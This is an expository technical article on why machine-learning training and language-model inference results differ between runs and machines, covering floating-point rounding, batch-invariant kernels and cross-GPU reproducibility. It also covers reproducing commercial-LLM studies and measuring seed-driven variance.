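The seed fixes the random choices, but it has no influence on rounding. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, which is 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that. Writing $\oplus$ for an addition followed by rounding,

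$$(2^{24} \oplus 1) \oplus 1 = 16{,}777{,}216 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 2^{24} \oplus (1 \oplus 1) = 16{,}777{,}218$$

In the calculation on the left, the first addition gives 16,777,217, which lies halfway between two numbers the format can represent. The standard rule for ties rounds it down here to 16,777,216, and adding the second 1 gives the same result. In the calculation on the right, the two 1s are added first, and their sum, 2, can be added to the large number without any rounding.

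Training consists largely of long sums. Each entry in a matrix product is one, and so is a gradient, which adds up contributions from all the examples in a batch. A GPU divides such a sum among many parallel threads and then adds up their partial sums. Each addition is rounded, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, $2^{24} + 1 + 1 + 1$ comes to 16,777,216 if one thread adds from left to right, and 16,777,218 if two threads add two numbers each. One thread adding from right to left reaches 3 before it adds the large number, and gets 16,777,220, because the true total of 16,777,219 is halfway between two representable numbers and rounds up.

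Any of these methods gives the same answer every time if the program always adds in the same order. Atomic addition lets many threads add to the same place in memory without overwriting each other, but the order of the additions depends on when each thread arrives, so it can change from run to run.

Automatic kernel selection can also make runs differ. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and several kernels usually exist for the same mathematical operation. The first time NVIDIA's cuDNN library runs a convolution of a given size, it can time several algorithms and keep the fastest. Timings fluctuate, so the next run on the same machine may use a different algorithm that adds numbers in a different order. Disabling the timing keeps the choice the same, but the chosen algorithm may still use atomic additions, so PyTorch has a separate setting for each problem.

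Only some tuning choices can change a kernel's numerical results. Yang and colleagues show that how far ahead a kernel loads its data changes its speed but normally not the order in which it adds numbers, whereas the number of threads can change both. They built a checker that groups compiled kernels it can prove will return identical bits, so automatic tuning can look for the fastest kernel within one group.

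A difference in the last digit changes the gradient, which changes the weights, so every later step starts from different weights. A later section covers measurements of how much the final results differ.

### One machine and many

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose training outsiders can audit. The paper separates determinism, which concerns a single machine, from reproducibility, which it defines as bitwise-identical results across machines, such as an NVIDIA GPU and an ordinary processor. This is a far narrower sense of reproducibility than Gundersen's. A run can be deterministic on each of two machines and still give a different result on each.

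Library makers promise only the first property, and only under certain conditions. PyTorch does not guarantee completely reproducible results across releases, across platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds. NVIDIA expects identical results only with the same GPU architecture, library versions and number of GPUs. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), the cuDNN documentation states that no routine is guaranteed to give bitwise-identical results across architectures. Yang and colleagues report that results from Intel's mathematics library repeat only while the executable, the instruction set and the number of threads stay the same.

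Machines can differ in how they round as well as in the order in which they add. Many chips can compute $a \times b + c$ as one fused multiply-add, which rounds once, or as two instructions, which round twice. The compiler determines which is used, and the choice may vary with the kind of chip. For example, in decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, computing $1.23 \times 1.11 - 1.36$ as two instructions rounds the product from 1.3653 to 1.37 and gives 0.01, while the fused instruction gives 0.0053. The two methods usually differ only in the last digit, but subtracting a nearly equal number makes the relative difference much larger.

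Chips also handle numbers very close to zero differently. In the 32-bit format, nonzero numbers smaller in magnitude than about $10^{-38}$ are called subnormal. They are stored with fewer digits and are slow to compute with. Donaghy and colleagues report that Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025) point out in *RepDL* that logarithms can also differ, because the standard GNU library and Intel's library compute them with different precision.

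The same seed does not give the same random numbers everywhere. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each use their own generator, and on a GPU the number a thread receives may depend on how the program divides the work. Copying a generator's whole internal state, which for the popular Mersenne Twister consists of 624 integers and a position, does not always solve the problem. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) tried this with two generators in four Python libraries in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*. Several of the implementations matched the original algorithm, but PyTorch's version of the Philox generator could not reproduce the original's sequence. A more dependable method is to calculate each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so that the millionth number is the same on any device.

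Changing the number of devices can alter both the data order and the arithmetic. When several GPUs train one model, each usually shuffles and loads its own share of the data, so four GPUs form different batches than two would. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining a single sequence of training examples before dividing it among the devices. With $R$ devices, example $m$ goes to the device whose number is the remainder of $m$ divided by $R$. If the total batch size stays the same, each training step then uses the same examples for any suitable number of devices. A data loader described in PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) also keeps the combined batches identical when the number of GPUs changes.

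Even with identical batches, training on four GPUs instead of two can produce different weights, because four GPUs divide the sums differently. The effect is larger in the low-precision formats that developers use to make training cheaper. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split an eight-billion-parameter language model over four GPUs instead of two and compared the tokens (units of text) it predicted. The split changed 18 times as many predictions in a 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

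### What exact repetition costs

According to Hatta, Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model in 2022. They recorded the random choices of one training run, replayed them in the next, and patched the nondeterministic operations. Since then, the main difficulty has been doing this at the scale of large language models without slowing training too much.

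*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of large language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company's engineers removed nondeterminism from training. In the backward pass of attention, many groups of GPU cores used to add their contributions to the same memory with atomic operations. The engineers gave each group its own memory and added up the results afterwards in a fixed order. Another part of the model sends each token to a few specialized subnetworks, often on other devices. Several devices had written to the same memory there, and the positions of their data could vary, so the engineers set the order of the tokens in advance and separated the memory areas. They also made the result for each token independent of the rest of its batch, which matters most when a company serves a model to many users. These changes make results repeatable on one system, but don't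 guarantee that another maker's chips would return the same bits.

Xie and colleagues aim for that wider guarantee with RepDL, a Microsoft library with the same commands as PyTorch. They round every basic operation correctly, so each result is the exact answer rounded to the number format, and they fix the order of every sum. Fixing the order doesn't have to leave most of a GPU idle, because a network has many separate sums and each core can work through its own from beginning to end. In one common image network, some layers each have 802,816 sums per image, while an NVIDIA A100 has 6,912 cores.

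RepDL uses fused multiply-add everywhere, while Donaghy and colleagues forbid it everywhere. Either rule gives identical results across machines that run the same library, but results from the two libraries won't necessarily match. RepDL also works only in 32-bit precision. Lower-precision arithmetic has no standard, and GPU makers round its intermediate results in different ways, so fixing the order of operations would not be enough. Xie and colleagues present no experiments testing the guarantee, and Microsoft's *RepDL* page describes the library as a project for "academic and non-production purposes".

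Rhyner and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by making the sums exact. If a program adds without rounding and rounds only the total, the order no longer matters: $2^{24} + 1 + 1 + 1$ comes to 16,777,220 however the threads divide it. Exact addition is usually slow, but 4-bit numbers have so few digits that the chips' built-in 32-bit arithmetic can often add their products without rounding. In tests on one model, 99.2% of matrix-multiplication outputs could be summed in any order without rounding. CertiSum checks for this during training with little computation and recomputes the outputs that fail. For operations where the check would rarely succeed, it uses slower exact routines from the start. In 200-step training runs, the weights and the rest of the training state were bitwise identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs.

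| Method | What stays bitwise identical | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for large models, as Rhyner and colleagues list it | Repeated runs | 2% more time |
| Deterministic attention, according to *DASH* | Repeated runs | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Repeated runs | "Minimal" |
| RepDL, by Xie and colleagues | Runs on different processors and GPUs | A mild slowdown, with no figure |
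| CertiSum, by Rhyner and colleagues | Runs on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and with the work divided differently among GPUs | 11.8–60.5% more time per step for larger inputs, 15.4–77.3% for smaller ones |

These overheads have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The figure for attention comes from *DASH* (2026), which also presents a schedule that makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. CertiSum's figures compare it with the same 4-bit training without exact sums, and for larger inputs it was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training. A comparison within one system suggests that making different machines agree adds most of the overhead. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead for EasyScale, a 2023 system, of less than 1% on one type of GPU and 236% across types.

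A training run usually only needs to repeat exactly on one type of machine, and the settings in the first table are the place to start. Anyone without the original hardware should expect small differences and compare them with the usual variation between runs.

### Defaults and tests in practice

In 2022 Gundersen, Shamsaliei and Isdahl examined whether machine-learning platforms, the services and tools on which researchers run experiments, provide repeatable results without extra effort. They listed the features a platform should have. According to Strnad and colleagues' summary, no platform supported every feature, and running the same experiment on four of them gave statistically significant differences in results. The study's description of those products is now out of date, and some defaults have improved. NVIDIA's toolkit, for example, has turned on most of its deterministic settings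 by default since version 7.0.1, although users of PyTorch itself still have to turn them on.

A project might at least notice when somebody changes a setting that matters. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, tested this by making deliberate changes to published research code. Each of his 39 cases paired a code repository with one change:

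- raising a seed by one;
- allowing newer versions of a library where the authors had specified an exact one;
- removing the instruction to keep the mix of classes equal in the training and test data;
- adding one more fold to cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests on each in turn.

He then ran a check already in the repository, such as a test or a documented example, and recorded whether it failed. He chose the repositories, changes and checks before running anything, to avoid favouring any outcome.

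In 26 of the 39 cases, the unaltered code would not run under the chosen check. Repairing the environment raised the number of usable cases from 13 to 24. In one of these, the looser library requirement had installed the same version as before, so nothing had changed. The checks detected 2 of the other 23 changes, both to library versions. In the main batch of 29 cases, they detected none of the five seed changes that Shulepov could test.

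The numbers are small, and a missed change doesn't make a project irreproducible, as Shulepov stresses. The misses are also less surprising because 22 of the 29 checks in the main batch required only that the program finish without an error, and none compared a result with a stored value. An ordinary test can reasonably ignore the seed, since a sound conclusion should hold with a different one. Checking that a rerun is identical requires a stricter test, but that test can take little compute. It can train for ten steps in the frozen environment and compare the checksum of the weights with one stored beside the code. The 26 failures to run are probably the more serious finding for anybody planning a rerun, because the other steps are useless without a working environment.

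### What exact repetition is good for

Exact repetition is most useful for debugging. If the loss jumps at step 80,000, an engineer with a deterministic program can restart from a checkpoint just before the jump and reproduce it as often as she likes, taking more measurements each time. Exact repetition also allows stricter tests. When two versions of a kernel add numbers in different orders, a test has to allow some difference between their outputs, and Rhyner and colleagues warn that this tolerance can let incorrect kernels pass. If the outputs should be bitwise identical, the test can treat any difference as a fault.

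Bertrand and colleagues give the example of a network that reaches 91% to 94% accuracy on most runs and 74% on one. The cause might be the shuffling, the initial weights, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If runs repeat exactly, the researcher can keep the bad run's shuffling and dropout, change only the initial weights, and see whether the accuracy recovers. Bertrand and colleagues argue that the cause must be one of the random elements because computers are deterministic, but this holds only once the researcher has dealt with atomic additions and the other sources of run-to-run variation described above.

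Isolating the effect of one change requires a separate random number generator for each purpose. If the whole program draws from one sequence, adding a layer uses up some of the numbers and changes every later draw. The researcher then also changes the initial weights of other layers and the order of the images without realizing it.

Even with separate generators, a single pair of runs doesn't show that a change is an improvement. The two versions start from the same weights and batches, so a difference at the first step comes from the change. After that their weights diverge, and the difference in final accuracy reflects both the change and chance. Repeating both runs exactly would give the same difference every time, which can make it look more certain than it is.

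Deterministic mode can also hide a bug. A faulty program may read memory it has never written to and use whatever values are there. Normally, its results may then vary between runs for no obvious reason, which hints at the bug. In deterministic mode, PyTorch by default fills new memory with a fixed value, so the program may give the same wrong answer on every run. Turning off this setting, `fill_uninitialized_memory`, for a few runs can bring the variation back.

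## Repeating an experiment on a language model

Many machine-learning experiments now test a language model that has already been trained. The researcher sends it several hundred questions, scores the answers and reports the percentage correct. The model's weights stay fixed, so random starting weights and shuffled training data don't make the results vary between runs. But the same question can get a different answer each time, and a company that runs the model may change or withdraw it before anyone checks the result.

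### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program draws the next token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The researcher chooses the temperature $T$, and a lower temperature gives the most likely tokens a higher probability. At temperature zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score. This requires no random numbers, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

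A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Horace He published the best-known analysis of this in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Nowrin summarizes the experiment in slides named after the post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to differ at the 103rd.

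Thinking Machines found that when a model is only answering prompts, differences between repeated runs rarely come from parallel threads adding numbers in an unpredictable order, which most people had blamed. Atomic additions cause this in training, but the forward pass almost never needs them, and a server that processes exactly the same batch twice produces bit-for-bit identical results.

A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because processing them together is much faster, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The GPU's software library then picks a kernel to suit that size. A large batch has enough separate sums to occupy every core. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the library may split each sum among several of them. The same request can therefore have its numbers added in a different order, with different rounding, depending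 on how busy the server is. This can change the answer even though other users' text never enters the sums, and a user can neither see nor control the batch size.

Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, repeats a short test from the post. The test multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the top row of a batch of 2,048. The two results should be equal, but they differed by as much as 1,669. That difference is small relative to the partial totals in these sums, which reach about a billion.

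### One flip in numbers

Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. As an invented example, suppose the text so far ends in "I", the two most likely next tokens are "know" and "have", and each token's score is a sum of three terms. The program rounds after every addition.

| Token | Terms | Small terms first | Large term first |
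|---|---|---|---|
| know | 16, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.07, then 16.07, which rounds to **16.125** | 16.03 rounds to 16, then 16.04 rounds to **16** |
| have | 16, 0.07, −0.05 | 0.02, then 16.02, which rounds to **16** | 16.07 rounds to 16.125, then 16.075 rounds to **16.125** |

The exact sums are 16.07 for "know" and 16.02 for "have", so "know" should score higher. It does if the program adds the small terms first, but "have" scores higher if the program starts with the large one. Real scores are sums of thousands of terms, and GPUs usually keep more digits during a sum and round to 16 bits when they store the result. But they round this way in every layer of the network, and small differences still reach the final scores.

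Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded two answers to the same question in which the more probable next word flipped between "know" and "have". In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The ratio of the first two probabilities is $e^{0.125}$, so the words' scores differed by 0.125, which is a single step of the number format if the scores lay between 16 and 32.

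Once two runs differ in one token, each continues from a different text, so the answers soon have little in common. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then at six per second, so that the server grouped them. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

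Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined the probabilities instead of the text. They tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three types of NVIDIA GPU and one Huawei chip. They put each test question in a batch of 2, 4, 8 or 16 with randomly chosen questions and ran each combination 50 times. At every step until the answers diverged, they tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

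The variation was substantial only for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the softmax flattens the effect at the extremes. At temperature one, a small change $\Delta z$ in a token's score changes its probability by roughly

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

A change of 0.1 in the score moves a probability of 0.5 by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1 percentage points. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in stability mainly because some make more choices between tokens with similar probabilities or write longer answers. They suggest that a researcher could estimate an experiment's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run.

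### Making the answer independent of the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if it returns the same bits for a request regardless of what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines rewrote normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that involve long sums, to be batch-invariant. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size, even when another would be faster.

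Attention is harder to make repeatable, because the server caches intermediate results for earlier tokens and may process a text in several parts. In Zhang's example, the server works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Processing them separately takes three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, while processing all 128 together takes four, so the sums are grouped differently. The server can avoid this by putting the new tokens into the cache first and fixing the size of the pieces rather than their number.

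With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Thinking Machines reported that the kernels were about 20% slower at matrix multiplication than NVIDIA's library. Gond and colleagues measured the same kernels as 63% slower with matrices from the Llama model on an H100 GPU. They attribute this to the kernels not using several features of the newer chip.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) followed within two weeks. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on a server, built the new kernels into it. They sent prompts to an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model in varying batches, 50 times per test. In normal mode one prompt produced 18 different outputs, while in deterministic mode every prompt produced only one. Deterministic mode increased running time by 34% on average with the two faster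 attention libraries, compared with the 61.5% slowdown in the Thinking Machines post. Starting the server with `--enable-deterministic-inference` turns the mode on.

SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, which makes answers repeatable at temperatures above zero. It derives the random numbers from the seed by a fixed calculation, so they don't depend on the other requests in the batch. When LMSYS described the mode, it did not yet work for mixture-of-experts models, and it needed further changes to work for a model spread over more than two GPUs.

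Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request on a server even if only one needs a repeatable answer. In their test, 11 simultaneous requests ran at 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to switch the whole batch to the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, reached 911 by generating quickly and checking afterwards:

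1. The server writes a few dozen tokens in the normal way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It feeds those tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size. The library chooses the order of addition by the size of its input, so this second pass always adds in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the second pass's token at that point and discards the rest.
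4. It replaces the cached intermediate results with those of the second pass, then continues.

The second pass takes little time because it processes all the tokens at once, whereas generating them takes one step per token. Checking longer stretches is more efficient, but a mismatch then means recomputing more tokens. The server had to recompute 46% of its tokens when it checked 256 at a time, but only 7% when it checked 32. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together. Even when every answer had to be repeatable, as in a benchmark run, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads.

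The slowdown from batch-invariant kernels can also be reduced. Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek wrote a batch-invariant matrix multiplication for DeepSeek-V4 that is at least as fast as the usual split sums in most major cases. For a small experiment, sending one request at a time to a private server avoids variation from batching without special kernels, but it is slow.

Whichever method the experimenter uses, she should test it by sending a prompt alone, sending it again among many others, and comparing the outputs. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, but monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a failure of batch invariance in vLLM on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs.

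### Getting the same answer on another GPU

Batch-invariant kernels don't make different types of GPU produce the same output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on mathematics and programming problems in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The prompts and weights were the same in every set-up.

Accuracy varied most for a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. Yuan and colleagues describe this in their abstract as "up to 9% variation", a phrase later papers repeat. The figure is a standard deviation, although the phrase sounds like the gap between the best and worst results. That gap must be at least 17 points for 12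 values with this standard deviation. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points. A single run is therefore an unreliable measure of accuracy when the test set is small and the model writes long answers.

The number format made the biggest difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, accuracy on AIME'24 didn't vary at all, and the model's answers diverged at some point on 2.2% of MATH500 problems, compared with over 90% in bfloat16. The effect of batch size is less clear. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues saw more with larger ones, so neither small nor large batches are a safe choice in general.

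Running everything in 32 bits doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each weight matrix to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than running everything in 32 bits, and outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems. It makes rounding differences smaller, but the order in which numbers are added still depends on the type of GPU.

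Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fix the order of additions as well. Their system, ReproFuse, also stores 16-bit weights and calculates in 32 bits. It chooses every kernel setting from the matrix dimensions alone, without timing alternatives on the local chip. It avoids the GPU's specialized matrix units, whose rounding differs between generations, and uses only the standard fused multiply-add. If it has to split a sum, it adds the partial totals in a fixed order.

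Three models were tested on four benchmarks, using A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. In bfloat16, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the combination of model and benchmark. With LayerCast, the figure was at most 0.51%, and five of the 12 combinations had some divergence. With ReproFuse, only one problem diverged. In that problem, two tokens had exactly equal scores on the H100, and the difference came from the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. The final answer was the same on all three GPUs. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits.

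Cooper and colleagues also explain why higher precision alone never removes the last flips. A token flips when the difference between two GPUs exceeds the gap between the two best scores. For small gaps, the share of steps with a gap below $x$ is roughly proportional to $x$, with a constant between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. Only a shift in one direction can cause a flip, so for a typical shift $\Delta$ and a constant of 0.1 the chance of a flip at each token is about $q = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times \Delta$. The chance that an answer of $L$ tokens diverges is then $1-(1-q)^L$. Their median shifts give these rough estimates:

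| Arithmetic | Median shift between GPUs | Answer of 300 tokens diverges | Answer of 10,000 tokens diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.063 | 61% | almost always |
| LayerCast (A100 and L40S) | 0.000018 | 0.03% | 0.9% |

Increasing the precision tenfold reduces the number of flips to about a tenth, but never to zero. Cooper and colleagues' fuller version of this calculation overestimated the measured divergence by a median factor of 1.5. This is close enough to lend some support to Fu and colleagues' idea of predicting sensitivity from token probabilities, although the prediction also requires knowing the typical shift between machines.

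### Models that only a company can run

All these remedies require control of the server. Many experiments use a commercial model through the company's interface, where the researcher cannot inspect the weights, choose the GPU or see the batch. Researchers outside the company therefore cannot guarantee an identical rerun, because they cannot hold the environment fixed. As Hatta points out, the company can also change the model or withdraw the service.

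Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tried to reproduce software-engineering research that used language models. They collected 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those seemed to come with complete, working code and data, and only five were complete enough to run. They repeated each of the five experiments up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500. They counted an original figure as reproduced if it fell inside a computed range that contained 95% of their results.

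None of the five papers passed on every figure. Two passed on most, and three failed. The table gives one figure from each.

| Task | Model version in the original | Original figure | 95% range of the repeats | Verdict on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs into other languages | "GPT-4", undated | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarizing PHP code | GPT-3.5, undated | 19.99 | 16.6–17.0 | Not reproduced |
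| Writing regular expressions | June 2023 version, in the paper but not the code | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws | GPT-3.5, undated | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing computer logs | Dated | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | Partly reproduced |

The failures don't show that the original figures were wrong. For the first four papers, the team had to guess the model version or use a later one, so it may have tested a different model. In the study of code summaries, a new way of writing prompts had beaten the standard one, but in the repeats it did worse on Python and PHP, which reversed the conclusion for those languages. The test was easier to pass for the study of security flaws, because one of its measures ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, a range wide enough to include almost any original figure.

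Most papers failed long before this stage, for reasons mostly unrelated to language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data, and 15 supplied material too incomplete to repair. Eight didn't identify the model used, and only 29 reported the temperature. Among the 18 that had looked promising, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified library versions, each affecting six papers. Five papers relied on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn. This was the only obstacle specific to commercial models, and the team couldn't fix it. Half of the papers with ACM's badge for reusable artifacts no longer met its requirements a year later.

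The sample covers one company's models and two conferences, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Angermeir and colleagues didn't ask the original authors for help, which kept the test independent but probably lowered the number of papers whose experiments they could run.

### What an experimenter can still keep

Experimenters can avoid some of these losses by recording details at the time of the experiment. Each recorded detail makes a particular check possible later.

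| What to keep | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Dated model version, and the dates of the queries | Others can query the same version while the company offers it, and can tell later whether they are testing a different one |
| Every prompt exactly as the model received it | Others can put the same questions to this model or another |
| Temperature, other sampling settings, length limit and any seed | Others can repeat the queries under the same conditions |
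| Raw outputs, with token probabilities if the interface returns them | Anyone can score the answers again and recompute the analysis, even after the company withdraws the model |
| Several answers to each prompt, from different days | A later team can judge whether its result differs by more than the usual run-to-run variation |
| The same experiment on an open-weight model, with its weights, server software, number format and type of GPU | Others can do an identical rerun, and can test whether the conclusion holds for a model that nobody can withdraw |

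Outsiders cannot verify that a dated version of a model stays the same, so they have to rely on the company's promise. OpenAI says of its dated models that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test this but found too few papers that had specified a version. An experimenter can run a modest test by sending the same few dozen prompts several times at the start of a project and again at the end. If the answers differ more between the two dates than within each date, something has probably changed.

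Researchers can easily fail to record the exact prompt, because software often inserts their question into a template. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for one Llama model adds the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, identical questions became different prompts, and up to 37.6% of the answers differed between GPUs for that reason alone. They had to hold the date constant to measure the effect of the hardware. Saving the finished prompt, rather than just the question and the template's name, would have revealed the problem.

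For an experiment on a commercial model, raw outputs are probably the most valuable item, since they are the only one that doesn't depend on the company. A second team can use them to check whether the scoring program marked correct answers wrong, or to try a stricter rule for what counts as correct, but cannot use them to prove that the model wrote those answers.

The parallel run on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) can show that the prompts, code and scoring work, and whether the claimed effect appears in a second model. It cannot confirm the commercial model's score. If a new way of prompting helps both models, the claim no longer depends entirely on a commercial model that may become unavailable. About half of the 85 papers made no comparison with an open model.

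## Measuring how much results vary between runs

Anyone who reports that one method beats another by half a point needs to know whether two runs of the same method often differ by that much.

### Fixed seeds and new seeds

An experimenter can measure run-to-run variation by running the program many times, either with every seed fixed or with new seeds for each run. With fixed seeds, the initial weights, data order and other random choices stay the same, so any spread in the scores comes from the software and hardware. If the seeds change, the spread also includes the effects of the initial weights, data order, dropout and, if a language model samples its answers, the sampling.

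Repeating a run with a fixed seed on one machine can't show how much results vary between machines; measuring that requires runs on several machines. In *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026), a study of a protein language model, the scores from repeated runs with the same seed matched on each of two GPUs but differed between the GPUs.

The two designs overlap in what they measure. Let $S$ stand for the random choices that the seed determines and $E$ for everything that can vary in the environment, such as the order of additions. The score $Y$ of one run is then

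$$Y = \mu + a(S) + b(E) + c(S,E)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score, $a$ the average effect of a seed, $b$ the average effect of an environment, and $c$ the interaction, which depends on the particular combination. If $S$ and $E$ vary independently, the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2$$

Runs with a fixed seed measure $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2$, averaged over the possible seeds. Runs with new seeds in a deterministic environment measure $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2$. Adding the two would count the interaction, $\sigma_c^2$, twice.

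Sources of randomness often interact strongly, because training amplifies tiny differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that pairs of networks from short training runs disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of their predictions when the runs differed only by a slight change to one initial weight. In full-length training, with 4,000 runs per setting, varying only the initial weights, only the data order or only the random alterations to the images produced as much variance as varying all three.

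The same formula works for any two sources. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the final loss of language models with 300 million parameters, using five runs per setting. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Squaring these figures and solving for the three parts attributes 23% of the variance to the weights, 14% to the order and 63% to their interaction. Five runs are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but a large interaction explains why removing one source of variation may hardly reduce the total. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) object to removing noise just to make results repeat, because this hides such interactions.

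### Measurements from 2020 to 2023

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained LeNet5, a small digit classifier, on MNIST 16 times with the same code, data and machine but without fixing the seeds. Its accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. Four of the runs failed to learn much, with accuracies of 8.6%, 9.9%, 10.6% and 19.7%, when guessing would give about 10%. Pham and colleagues attribute these failures to unlucky initial weights. The other five networks they tested all had far smaller spreads. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, repeat the LeNet5 range without saying how unusual it was.

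| Network and dataset | New seeds: range | New seeds: standard deviation | Fixed seeds: range | Fixed seeds: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | 10.8 | 2.6 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| LeNet4, MNIST | 10.6 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 90.4 | 38.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNet38, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

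All figures are in percentage points. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs. The figures are somewhat high because each row shows the most variable of 11 combinations of library versions. A range also grows with the number of runs. Sixteen draws from a normal distribution span about 3.5 standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 0.8 points over 16 runs corresponds to a range of about 2.8 points.

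For the three larger networks, fixing the seeds didn't detectably reduce the variation. ResNet56 averaged 91.2% over 16 fixed-seed runs and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%. But the worst run of ResNet56 scored 90.4% and the best run of ResNet38 scored 91.4%, so a researcher who ran each network once could have ranked them in the wrong order. Only about a fifth of the 225 papers that Pham and colleagues examined used several runs to measure variation. In their survey of 901 researchers and practitioners, 84% were unaware or unsure that runs could differ even with fixed seeds.

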